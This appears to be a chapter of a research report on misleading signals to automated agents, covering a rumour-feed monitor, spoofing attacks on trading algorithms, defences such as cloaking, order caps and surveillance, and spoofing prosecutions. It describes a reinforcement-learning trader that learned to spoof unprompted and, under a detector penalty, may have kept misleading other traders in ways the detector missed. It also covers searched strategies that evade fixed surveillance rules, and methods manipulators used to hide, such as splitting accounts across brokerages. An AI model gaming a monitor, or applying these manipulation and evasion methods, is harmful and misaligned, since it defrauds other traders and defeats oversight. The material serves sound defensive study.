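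and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when promotion is at least 0.5 and p is zero. Take an airport feed of seven posts, of which five suggest a closure, one counts against it and one is irrelevant. Promotion is (0 + 5 − 1)/4 = 1 and no post proves the claim, so the alarm goes off. If an official closure notice replaces the irrelevant post, the alarm stays silent. After an alarm, the agent reads a fixed warning that the posts don't establish the claim. Throughout the test with the monitor, it could also answer "uncertain".

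Hu and colleagues tried this on four small open models with 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using the same procedure to build feeds for both. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When they replaced the names with fictional ones and generated new feeds, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

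These gains look less impressive when compared with an agent that never accepted any claim. It would be right about all 158 rumours and wrong about all 80 true claims, for an accuracy of 66.4% (158/238). With the monitor, the models reached 68.3 to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and each did worse on the feeds with real names. Much of the improvement may therefore come from accepting fewer claims of any kind, true or false, especially since the comparison added the "uncertain" option along with the warning.

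The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of feeds of randomly chosen posts in chronological order. This was an easy comparison, because random posts rarely promote any particular claim. The monitor found a post that proved the claim in only 38.8% of the feeds built around true claims, so up to 61% of those feeds could have set off a false alarm.

The monitor fails to recognize sound conclusions that depend on several posts. For example, two altitude readings from different times can together show that a plane descended rapidly. Hu and colleagues propose extending the monitor to trace such chains of reasoning. It would then have to distinguish valid links from the invented ones that caused the problem. The monitor also relies on the posts being accurate, so a fabricated closure notice would prevent it from raising an alarm.

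For now, an alarm works best as a reason to look for more evidence. For example, the agent could check the airport's own website before telling a traveller that the airport has closed.

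## Spoofing as an attack on trading algorithms

An agent that doubts a feed of posts can check other evidence before it acts. A trading algorithm may not have time to do this, and its main evidence is often an order book that anyone with an account can change. Spoofing directly affects only algorithms that predict prices from displayed orders. An algorithm that buys the same quantity every ten minutes, or trades on its own estimate of a share's worth, places the same orders whether or not someone is displaying 60 lots to sell. It may still get a different price if other traders react to that display.

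Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that public market data is anonymous, so an outsider can't tell which orders came from the same trader. In a simulation, researchers know who placed every order and can run the same trading day twice, with and without the spoofer.

### Why traders read the book

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated two kinds of trader. Zero-intelligence traders, as economists call them, estimate what a share is worth and set a price that leaves them a random profit margin. Belief-learning traders also keep track of which recent orders found a partner and which didn't. One that wants to buy estimates, for each price P,

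chance that a bid at P will trade = A / (A + R)

A is the number of recent bids at or below P that traded, plus the number of recent offers to sell at or below P. R is the number of recent bids at or above P that went unfilled. The trader picks the price with the highest expected profit, which is this chance multiplied by the difference between the share's value and P.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trader values a share at $10.10. At $10.00, A = 6 and R = 4, so a bid has a 60% chance of being filled and an expected profit of 6 cents. At $10.04, A = 9 and R = 1, so the chance is 90% and the expected profit is 5.4 cents. The trader therefore bids $10.00. A spoofer then places 20 buy orders at $10.00, which go unfilled. This raises R at that price to 24, which lowers the trader's estimated chance to 20% and its expected profit to 2 cents. The figures for $10.04 don't change, so the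 trader now bids $10.04, even though it still values the share at $10.10.

Wang and colleagues tested whether reading the order book is worthwhile by letting traders choose among seven zero-intelligence and four belief-learning strategies and searching for approximate equilibria. Without spoofing, at least some traders read the book in 16 of 18 simulated markets. The other two markets had few traders, each with fairly good information of its own, and a share value that fluctuated a lot. Markets with book-readers generally produced larger total gains from trade, and their prices stayed closer to the share's true value.

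### Who loses

The spoofer in this model keeps 200 units of buy orders one tick behind the best bid, in order books that average 12 or 30 units on each side. It reacts instantly, so nobody fills its orders. When Wang and colleagues added it to the markets and held every trader's strategy fixed, prices rose. In markets with 28 traders, the belief-learning traders lost 184 units of profit between them and the others gained 19. The net loss was just under 1% of the gains that trade could have produced. The spoofer didn't trade in this test, so the loss came from trades that went to the wrong traders or didn't happen.

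When traders could change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer of them read the order book, but in most markets some still did. Total gains also remained higher than in markets without book-readers. Ignoring the book is therefore the right response for only some traders. When both kinds remain in equilibrium, they earn the same on average, so a reader would gain nothing by switching.

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu et al., 2024) compared the spoofer's simple strategy with a tuned version and one that used reinforcement learning. Both were highly profitable and harmed the market more than the simple one did.

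Byrd simulated a market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and ten fast traders. The value traders compared the price with their own estimate, while the fast traders used the imbalance in the order book to predict the next price move. Over 1,160 simulated days, Byrd varied the size and position of the orders placed by a hand-written spoofer. The fast traders lost money, and their losses grew with the size of the spoofer's orders, up to a limit. The fast trader with the fastest connection lost the least. The other 1,000 traders, who ignored the order book, did slightly better than on days without spoofing.

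The table gives average daily results from a later experiment in the same market, with a spoofer that had learned its strategy by trial and error.

| Spoofer's order size (shares) | Spoofer's profit | Loss per slower book-reader | Gain per zero-intelligence trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 | $1,493 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 | $3,818 |
| 1,250 | $119,480 | $499,619 | $7,025 |
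| 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 | $7,732 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | $614,292 | $8,627 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 | $10,510 |

At 1,500 shares, the ten book-readers together lost about $5 million a day, and the spoofer kept only 2.4% of it. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book, presumably because they traded with the book-readers at distorted prices. When the number of shares rose from 1,500 to 2,500, the spoofer's profit halved while the book-readers' losses grew by more than a third. A spoofer's profit is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does.

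The dollar figures are surely too high for a real market, because these book-readers never adjust or quit, even after losing half a million dollars in a day. Nine of the ten also lost money when nobody spoofed, about $1,700 a day each, while the fastest earned about $2,000 a day.

Trained neural networks are vulnerable too. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, tested three trading agents that observe the ten best prices on each side of the order book. One of the three was a commercial partner's software. An adversary that could only place its own trades cut the agents' profits by 139%, 94% and 86%, so the first agent lost money. The adversary needed to know what its victim decided at each step. Ataiefard and Hemmati say many platforms publish this information, but an adversary couldn't get it from the anonymous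 data that Byrd describes.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof

The spoofer in the table began as an ordinary trading algorithm. Byrd gave it six actions: buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the market price, sell everything, cancel, refresh its offers, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. After ten simulated days of practice, it had learned to buy shares, display bids that pushed up the price, and sell. Its instructions didn't include spoofing, although the actions and order sizes that Byrd chose made the strategy easy to learn. A version that couldn't cancel orders or place bids below the market earned only about $400 a day.

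Byrd then tried to train the habit away. A detector looked at the algorithm's last 20 actions and scored them from 0 for honest to 1 for spoofing. The algorithm's reward for a profitable sale became

reward = profit × (1 − score)

The average score fell from 0.76 to 0.07, and daily profit fell from about $62,000 to $20,000. Byrd concludes that the algorithm had learned to make good money without spoofing.

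The other traders' results cast doubt on this. The retrained algorithm still earned about 40 times as much as the honest ones, and a typical book-reader still lost about $86,000 a day, compared with less than $1,800 when the algorithm couldn't cancel orders. The algorithm may have kept misleading the book-readers in ways that the detector scored as honest, because the detector had learned from a single hand-written spoofer. Byrd warns that this kind of training can only suppress behaviour that the detector recognises.

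Nandi and colleagues gave language models ordinary trading tasks. In 1,680 twelve-minute sessions, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 either bought 40 lots or acted as a market maker. Once a minute, the model received the order book and a list of its own orders, and replied with new ones. The surveillance rules raised alerts only for self-matches, in which an account trades with itself. These happened when a model placed an order that crossed one of its own earlier quotes, which looks more like carelessness than manipulation. Without controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, compared with 2 of 30 when its prompt contained a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

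Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design spoofing strategies that would escape the rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. But neither model received a reward for profit or learned from one session to the next, whereas Byrd's algorithm did both. These results therefore don't rule out that a language model trained on trading profit would also discover spoofing.

### How easy a given book is to spoof

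Some order books are much easier to manipulate than others. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which spoofing is more likely to be profitable when buying and selling interest is nearly balanced, when the false order is unlikely to fill, and when the spoofer wants to trade a lot relative to the volume in the book.

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated whether individual orders on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, could profit a spoofer. They trained a small neural network to predict how the price would move over the next second from the size of recent orders and their distance from the market price. For each new buy order, they imagined a trader who wanted to sell $100 worth of the same currency. If the buy order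 improved that trader's expected result, after allowing for the risk that somebody would fill it, they marked it as suspicious. For sell orders, they imagined a trader who wanted to buy.

Over four days in December 2024, the method marked 31% of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500. The marked orders are those that could have helped a spoofer, and they can include honest investors' orders. Fabre and Challet found that prices moved about three times as far after marked orders as after other large orders, and they take this as support for the method. This support is weak because the method selects orders that are predicted to move the price.

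Their results also complicate defence. Large Bitcoin orders affected the predicted price of Ether, another cryptocurrency, much more clearly than large Ether orders affected the predicted price of Bitcoin. An adversary might therefore steer an agent that trades Ether by placing false orders only in the Bitcoin order book.

### Hiding the best prices

An exchange can make its order book harder to manipulate by showing less of it. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes hiding the K best price levels on each side while still publishing every completed trade. If K is 2, an order one tick behind the best bid is hidden, so a spoofer has to move it further from the market price before anyone can react to it. The spoofer also can't see how many orders are ahead of its own, which makes an unwanted fill more likely. It could send small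 orders to probe for the hidden levels, but in simulations the effort and risk of probing outweighed the gains.

In a test by Nandi and colleagues in the ABIDES simulator, orders displayed one tick behind the best price moved the market by about a quarter of the bid-ask spread within five seconds. The same quantity displayed five ticks behind moved it a third as much. Part of that difference may not come from traders reading the order book, because orders near the best price also absorb trades that would otherwise have moved the price.

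Cloaking also hides information from honest traders, including some of the most useful information in the order book. Gould and Bonart's predictions for Nasdaq stocks used only the queues at the best prices, which are hidden when K is 1. Wang and colleagues found conditions under which cloaking deters spoofing and leaves traders better off overall. But in their simulations, markets where nobody could learn from the book generally had smaller gains from trade and less accurate prices, so hiding everything would usually be a mistake.

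According to Tao and colleagues, the Korea Exchange stopped publishing the total quantity on each side of the order book in 2002 to curb spoofing, but began showing ten price levels on each side instead of five. A spoofer can inflate the total with little risk because it includes orders so far from the market price that they will almost certainly never trade.

### Making orders harder to withdraw

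A minimum order lifetime bars traders from cancelling an order for a set period after they enter it. In the earlier example, that period would have to be longer than about 36 seconds to make the 60-lot trick unprofitable.

Requiring orders to stay open for even one second would disrupt a modern market. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq and the median order lasted less than a second. If a market maker had to leave 10 lots on offer for 36 seconds, it would expect to lose about $3 to sudden good news, as in the example, compared with the $10 it earns if the lots sell. To make up for this, it would have to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices at its customers' expense.

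A cancellation fee is even harder on honest traders. A market maker that cancels 95% of its orders withdraws 19 lots for each one it trades. At the 33 cents per lot needed to stop the 60-lot trick, it would pay more than $6 in fees for each $1 it earned. Supporters argue that fees discourage strategies that rely on constant cancellation. Critics, whom Wang and colleagues also cite, say fees drive away the traders who provide liquidity and could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

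Imposing the cost only on manipulators would avoid this problem. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled a trader who is building up a portfolio and can spoof when no seller is available. When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was often among the best choices. Raising its cost from 1 to 4.53 units eliminated it, but making it fail half the time, or even nine times out of ten, did not. The model is a grid with eight positions, so the exact numbers mean little. It still illustrates why unreliability alone is a weak deterrent, because a spoofer who loses little from each failure can keep trying. A fine can have the same effect as the higher cost, but only if somebody can identify the spoofer.

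An exchange can instead restrict the accounts that cancel most. *TradeGauntlet* includes a control that rejects new orders from any account whose cancellation rate over the past half hour is above 90%. In twelve-minute sessions, it reduced a simulated large market maker's trading volume by about 9%. In hour-long sessions, it repeatedly locked the market maker out. Together with a cap on order size, it cut volume from 301 lots to 74. Spoofing strategies that Nandi and colleagues found by automated search still benefited from their false orders when the cancellation control was on.

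In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. If the exchange keeps the orders secret until the auction closes, no agent can react to the 60 lots, and any of those lots still in the auction at the close may trade. If it publishes a provisional price during the interval, a spoofer can move that price with orders and cancel them just before the close, unless the rules forbid late cancellations.

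Wang, Byrd and Nandi all simulate markets that match orders continuously, so their results can't be used to estimate how well batch auctions would work. Honest traders would have to wait for each auction. If orders were secret, traders would also lose the information in the order book, and prices are less accurate in a market that hides everything.

### Capping what one account can display

If larger false orders do more harm, capping order size should reduce that harm. Another simulation, *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020), found that a spoofer profits when it displays more orders than are already waiting in the book. The losses in Byrd's simulation also kept growing as the false orders got larger.

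Nandi and colleagues found a different result in ABIDES, where a display six times the quantity usually shown at the best price moved the market no more than a display equal to that quantity. Byrd used the same simulator but with different traders, including the ten who react to imbalance. How much a cap helps may therefore depend on which traders are reading the order book.

Nandi and colleagues measured the spoofer's gain in their simulator by running each session with and without a price response to displayed orders and taking the difference. They partly assumed this response. In one version, prices jump when the imbalance between buy and sell orders passes a threshold the researchers chose. In another, prices move in proportion to the imbalance, at a strength the researchers also chose. The remaining versions take the strength from data on Nasdaq stocks from a single day in June 2012.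 Such data shows that imbalance predicts prices, but it does not show that one trader's false orders would move them as much.

An automated search then looked for the best spoofing strategy under each cap. The table compares the results for proportional responses, where the cap is a multiple of the median quantity at the best prices.

| Cap on each side | Reduction in the best gain found | Effect on honest traders |
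|---|---|---|
| Twice the usual quantity | About 37 to 44% | Little effect on small traders; a patient market maker trades 31% less but earns about the same |
| Equal to the usual quantity | About 59 to 67% | A program that buys gradually completes 20 percentage points less of its order; large market makers can hardly trade |

The looser cap was less effective when the simulated price responded only to orders within three ticks of the best price. It then removed 16% of the gain in one setting, 24% in another and none in a third. All these percentages are rough, because repeated searches sometimes found noticeably better strategies.

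Caps usually come with other limits, which can reduce trading more than the cap does. A set of controls that included the looser cap reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. The cap accounted for only 9 of the 89 orders the controls rejected, while a limit on how many price levels one account may occupy accounted for 63, because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices.

### Surveillance

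Unlike the other defences, which restrict everyone, surveillance is meant to identify the spoofer, but investigators rarely have complete information. Tao and colleagues note that an exchange's clearing house can often identify only the broker that sent an order, and that a spoofer can spread orders over several brokers and exchanges.

Nandi and colleagues wrote fixed rules that raise an alert when, for example, an account displays an unusually large order, trades on the other side and soon cancels. A simple spoofer set off the rules in every test session. The automated search, which lost points for each alert, found strategies that set off none in 2,400 sessions. When prices responded strongly, one of these strategies gained about 81% as much as the simple spoofer. A search can evade a fixed rule by finding behaviour that fails to meet just one of its conditions.

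The strategies found by search still lost money overall, because they paid the bid-ask spread on every real trade, and the false orders only reduced the loss. They also depended on calm markets. When Nandi and colleagues took strategies found without any controls and replayed them on real price movements, more than half of the sessions raised alerts. A new search on real prices reduced this to about one session in ten, but in one setting avoiding alerts eliminated about 70% of the gain.

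The researchers then tried two other detectors. One measured how many orders and cancellations an account sent for each trade. The other learned to separate spoofing from honest trading using seven features of an account's activity.

| Detector | Searched spoofing sessions flagged | Large honest market maker's sessions flagged | Other honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
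| Orders per trade | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The learned detector's perfect record is limited evidence that it would catch other kinds of spoofers, because it was trained on strategies from the same family as those in the test. All of these strategies completed their real trades in a way that the honest programs did not. A spoofer that traded more like the honest programs might escape detection, but Nandi and colleagues didn't test one.

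The detector's false alarms could also overwhelm an investigator. If one in 1,000 sessions by large market makers involved spoofing, it would flag that session and about 150 honest ones. An exchange that followed up every large order that Fabre and Challet's method marked would have had about 2.7 million to review in four days.

A lack of alerts can be misleading too. One of the fixed rules raises an alert when an account's orders add up to at least three times the usual quantity. If a cap stops accounts at twice the usual quantity, the alert can never go off. A trader's profit from the effect of its own displayed orders doesn't prove spoofing either. The patient market maker, which Nandi and colleagues designed to be honest, gained more from the price response than any of the searched strategies did in the same setting.

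Detectors and manipulators will also adapt to each other. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, modelled this with two networks. One rewrites a manipulator's orders to resemble an ordinary trader's while still serving their purpose, and the other tries to distinguish the rewritten orders from the ordinary trader's. The rewritten orders came to resemble a market maker's quotes and looked quite different from the original manipulation. Wang and Wellman suggest training detectors on these disguised orders, but as with KataGo's adversarial training, new versions of a known attack may still succeed.

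## What the spoofing prosecutions show

A surveillance alert can point to a suspicious account, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. In US futures markets, that depends on the trader's intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 amended the Commodity Exchange Act to prohibit "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Each count of spoofing can bring up to ten years in prison and $1 million in penalties, according to *Spoofing*, a lawyers' guide by Stephens, Fardon and colleagues (2019).

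### Why intent carries the whole offence

Cancelling an order is poor evidence of spoofing because honest traders cancel most of their orders too. *"Spoofing" as Fraud* (Peikin and Roller, 2019) cites a CFTC finding that traders cancel just over half of orders within half a second. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the anti-spoofing rule, argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. If he was right, and spoofers cancel, say, 99.5% of their false orders, then a cancellation multiplies the odds that an order was false by 99.5/98, or about 1.015. If 1% of all orders are false, about 1.015% of cancelled orders are false.

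Whether an order counts as spoofing depends on what the trader plans to do with it when entering it. A fill-or-kill order, which disappears unless somebody fills it at once, is legal even though it often ends in cancellation. So is a stop-loss order, which becomes active only when the price reaches a set level. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* reports that the appeals court in Coscia's case distinguished these orders from spoofing because their owners want them to trade if certain events happen, while a spoofer intends from the start to cancel. If somebody began to fill the order, an honest trader would be getting what she wanted, but a spoofer would hurry to withdraw the rest.

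A trader can break the rule without deceiving anyone and, in theory, with a single order. Stephens and colleagues describe a trader at Mizuho Bank who displayed large orders and cancelled them within seconds to see how the market would react, because he expected to trade there later. The CFTC did not allege that he had a genuine order on the other side. The bank paid $250,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. The rule is broader than the definition of a misleading valid signal, which requires an error by the agent, but it is also narrower because it doesn't cover a trader who starts a price movement with real trades, although other laws against manipulation might.

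### Coscia's decoy program

For the appeals court, Judge Ripple (2017), in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date:

1. Coscia's program offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market.
2. It displayed large orders to buy at $3.2740, then $3.2745, then $3.2750. The price rose and the five contracts sold.
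3. It bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and displayed orders to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices.
4. The price fell, the program bought its five contracts, and it cancelled the large orders.

All this took about two thirds of a second. A standard copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a gain of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts comes to $62.50. The program repeated the trick tens of thousands of times in several markets over about ten weeks in 2011, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

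Prosecutors could show what Coscia had planned because he had paid a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write it as code. Park testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy", which Park understood as an attempt to get a reaction from other algorithms. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once the small order had filled. It also cancelled them if they started to fill, which makes little sense for a trader who wants them filled.

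The trading records supported Park's account. On one exchange, 0.5% of Coscia's 24,814 large orders resulted in trades, compared with about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. A compliance director from the exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Comparing Coscia's large and small orders gives much better evidence than a high cancellation rate alone, because it shows that he treated the two kinds very differently.

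Coscia argued that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded with them. This was true, as it was of the 60-lot order, but it didn't settle what he intended. The jury convicted him on all counts after about an hour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Spoofing Conviction Gives Teeth to Dodd-Frank in Prosecuting Commodities Violations* (2015). He received three years in prison. Britain's financial regulator had already fined him £597,993 in 2013.

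His victims included some of the fastest trading firms in the world. A witness from Citadel said his firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and the founder of XTX Markets estimated his firm's loss in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. So even the first spoofing conviction involved a program that steered other programs.

### Trials won and lost

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London. Prosecutors linked his false orders to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. That day he changed his orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 lots traded. The government had emails in which he asked a programmer for features such as one that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). Stephens and colleagues report that he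 admitted a profit of $12.8 million and had to pay $38.6 million. After he helped prosecutors, a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home confinement.

Jitesh Thakkar owned the company that built software for Sarao. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and spoofing. During the trial, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) explains. The jury split ten to two in Thakkar's favour on the other charges, and the government dropped the case.

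James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, who traded precious metals at Deutsche Bank, faced wire fraud charges instead of spoofing charges. Wire fraud affecting a bank carries higher penalties and gives prosecutors ten years to bring a case instead of five. But it also requires deception, so the government argued that every order contains an "implicit representation" that the trader wants somebody to fill it. On this theory a spoof is a false statement, so it would fail the accuracy condition in the definition of a misleading valid signal. The argument doesn't change what an agent reading the order book sees, because the exchange's message contains only a price, a size and a time.

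JPMorgan Chase settled with the US authorities in September 2020 for $920 million over years of false orders in the precious metals and US government bond markets. Two of its metals traders, Michael Nowak and Gregg Smith, went to trial in 2022.

| Trial | Evidence besides trading records | Result | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, 2015 | Programmer's testimony, design of the program | Guilty on all counts | Three years |
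| Flotron, 2018 | Two former colleagues | Not guilty | None |
| Thakkar, 2019 | Software he built for Sarao | Jury split 10–2 for acquittal; government dropped the case | None |
| Vorley and Chanu, 2020 | Chat messages, a former colleague | Guilty of wire fraud, not guilty on some counts | A year and a day each |
| Nowak and Smith, 2022 | Chat messages, former colleagues | Guilty of fraud and spoofing, not guilty of racketeering conspiracy | A year and a day; two years |

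Insiders' testimony alone does not explain the outcomes. Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at a large bank, had regularly displayed orders at least ten times as large as his real ones and cancelled them within five seconds. Two former colleagues testified that he had taught them to spoof, but the jury acquitted him.

The charges may explain more. According to Perkins Coie, missteps by the prosecution left conspiracy as the only charge against Flotron, so the jury could convict him only if it found that he had agreed with others to spoof. Thakkar's case also depended on another person's scheme. In the trials that prosecutors won, the main charges concerned the defendants' own orders, and prosecutors had evidence of what the defendants were thinking when they placed them. Coscia's program was especially strong evidence because it set out the conditions for cancelling orders before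 it placed any. Five trials are too few to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the charges.

### Mingran Wang's notes

The most detailed recent case concerns Mingran Wang, a day trader in California who had no fast program and used orders of only 100 shares. He targeted more than 150 American Depositary Receipts (US-traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies), choosing ones that few people trade. The complaint by the US securities regulator, SEC (2026), describes how he manipulated the price of one of them, issued for the Japanese company Mabuchi Motor.

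On the morning of January 23, 2023, the lowest offer for the security was $7.38. In 27 seconds, Wang entered and cancelled eight orders to sell, nearly all at successively lower prices. He then left a ninth in place at $7.05. By then the lowest offer was $7.04, a cent below his own, so another seller had evidently followed him down. Between 10:29 and 10:53 he bought 4,400 shares through his wife's account at a different brokerage. He paid about $6.87 a share, the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Without his orders, the midpoint would have been around $7.03, so he saved about 16 cents a share, or roughly $700.

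The next day he displayed small buy orders at rising prices, sold all 4,400 shares at $7.15 or more, and made about $1,270 in total. His trades were the only ones in the security on either day.

Coscia displayed large orders and traded small amounts, but Wang displayed 100 shares at a time and traded 4,400. In a market with so few orders, a single small one could set the best price, which the price of his real trades depended on, so he didn't need to make the order book look heavy on one side. Neither a cap on the size of displayed orders nor a surveillance rule that flags only unusually large orders would have stopped him.

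He repeated the scheme more than 3,000 times between October 2021 and November 2024 and gained about $1.3 million, an average of roughly $430 each time. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that he placed the false orders through one account at one brokerage and made the real trades through three accounts at another. Each brokerage therefore saw only one side of the scheme.

Wang's own notes and statements were also evidence of his intent. In notes on his computer, he called hiding the "most important thing". He planned to vary the size and timing of trades, rotate between securities and trade less often, although he knew this would mean "sacrificing gains". He also wrote that hiding required some losses. The attacker in an illusory attack makes the same trade-off. Wang drafted excuses in case someone asked why his accounts were on both sides of a trade, such as having forgotten an order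 or clicked the wrong button. When investigators searched his home in July 2025, he told them he had tried to "walk the price up" to his advantage.

The 2010 rule applies to futures and other derivatives, not to shares, so prosecutors used a general law against securities fraud. Wang pleaded guilty in June 2026 to one count, which carries up to five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. Under a parallel civil settlement with the SEC (2026), he must show the complaint and judgment to any brokerage he uses for the next five years. The court will set any civil penalty later. His criminal sentencing was scheduled for September 30, 2026, and the outcome has not been widely reported.

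Without the notes, the government would still have had the timing of his orders and the link between the accounts. He might have used his prepared excuses to explain a few suspicious trades, but they would have been much harder to believe for 3,000 trades.

### Whether punishment deters

Anyone who relies on the law to protect an agent from spoofing needs five things to be true:

1. Somebody notices the manipulation.
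2. Investigators trace the orders to one person.
3. They can prove intent.
4. The courts can reach that person.
5. The penalty is large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it.

The chance that a scheme is punished is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose somebody notices half of all schemes, investigators trace 80% of those, they can prove intent in half of the traced cases, and 80% of those defendants are within reach. Then only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of schemes end in punishment, so the penalty has to exceed 6.25 times the gain to deter the scheme.

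Repetition makes detection more likely. If each use of a trick has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an investigation, 3,000 uses have a 95% chance of starting at least one. An adversary that needs to mislead an agent only once, for a large gain, faces much less risk than Mingran Wang did. Even he continued for three years. According to his notes, one brokerage eventually asked him about money laundering but not about his trading.

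Other traders have difficulty tracing the orders because they see anonymous data, but authorities can demand customer records, which makes tracing much easier. Using a relative's account seems to offer little protection once authorities investigate. It didn't protect Wang or the medical resident described in Chmiel (2025), *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K*, who allegedly traded through friends' and relatives' accounts. There may be others whom nobody has traced.

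Intent is the hardest element to prove when the only evidence is trading records. Stephens and colleagues write that these records alone are not enough, because traders cancel orders for many legitimate reasons. Almost every successful case above also had other evidence, whether from a programmer, a colleague, a chat or a private note. Spoofers who work alone and write nothing down are therefore probably harder to convict, and convictions can't show how many of them there are.

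Distance also protects some manipulators. Britain allowed Sarao's extradition, but not every country would. The SEC accused Avalon, a trading firm in Ukraine, of making more than $28 million through manipulation. It also pursued the New York broker that gave Avalon access to US markets, and a court froze Avalon's assets held there. A Boston case involved traders in China and the United States and more than 3,900 securities (SEC, 2025). Prosecutors charged one of the traders, Xiaosong Wang, in October 2019, but he did not plead guilty until September 2024 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Securities Trader Pleads Guilty to Market Manipulation Conspiracy*).

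The penalties vary widely. The last column of the table gives the gain from each scheme divided by the payment. If the chance of punishment is higher than this figure, the payment alone makes the scheme unprofitable on average.

| Defendant | Gain | Payment | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarao | $12.8 million | $38.6 million | 33% |
| Medical resident | About $374,000 | Over $500,000 | Just under 75% |
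| Mingran Wang, before any civil penalty | About $1.3 million | About $1.3 million | 100% |

If the only financial penalty is to give back the profit, a spoofer breaks even when caught and gains otherwise. The penalty then can't deter him unless he is certain to be caught, so any further deterrence has to come from prison. Suppose a trader would pay $500,000 to avoid a year in prison. Three years, as in Coscia's case, would be equivalent to a $1.5 million fine. If he also had to repay a $1.4 million gain, a 48% chance of punishment would be enough to deter him. *Securities Trader Sentenced for Market Manipulation Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, reports that Xiaosong Wang got 30 days in prison and forfeited $1,041,084. At the same $500,000 a year, his prison term adds only about $41,000 to the penalty. The office's *Weymouth Man Sentenced for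 Market Manipulation Conspiracy* reports that a defendant in a similar Boston case forfeited $7.75 million and served three months in prison, followed by nine months of home detention.

People also have to know about a threat for it to deter them. Mingran Wang began spoofing four years after the appeals court upheld Coscia's prison sentence. He acted on a mistaken belief about the punishment he risked. In notes from late 2024 or 2025, he guessed that the worst outcome would be a financial penalty, perhaps his 2024 gains plus something more.

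Wang's case doesn't prove that punishment fails, because only traders the law failed to deter end up in court. Those who considered spoofing and decided against it leave no record. His notes suggest that fear of discovery had some effect on him, since he planned to trade less often and accept losses to avoid attention. A firm like JPMorgan has more to lose than he did. It can't easily move abroad or hide its trades in a relative's account, and its traders leave years of messages on its own computers. Deterrence is therefore probably strongest against large, regulated firms and weakest against anonymous adversaries who need to succeed only once.

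### When the victim is a program

Coscia's orders tricked other firms' algorithms, and the appeals court treated this as evidence that the deception mattered. It also held that a scheme to defraud is enough for commodities fraud, even without a false statement, according to a published summary of Ripple's opinion.

Avraham Eisenberg's case was less straightforward. In October 2022 he used Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading and lending platform that runs on self-executing programs. He traded with himself to raise the price of the platform's token, MNGO. The platform's software valued his holdings at the new price and let him borrow about $110 million against them. He called this a successful and legal trading strategy.

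Eisenberg's case closely fits the definition of a misleading valid signal. The software accepted his trades and received accurate prices, but it wrongly treated the inflated price as a sign that his collateral was worth enough to cover the loan. He had inflated the price to cause that mistake.

In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three verdicts, for two reasons. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that he vacated the two commodities convictions because the government had not sufficiently linked the trading to New York, where it tried the case. This didn't settle whether the trading was manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the government could prosecute him again on those two charges.

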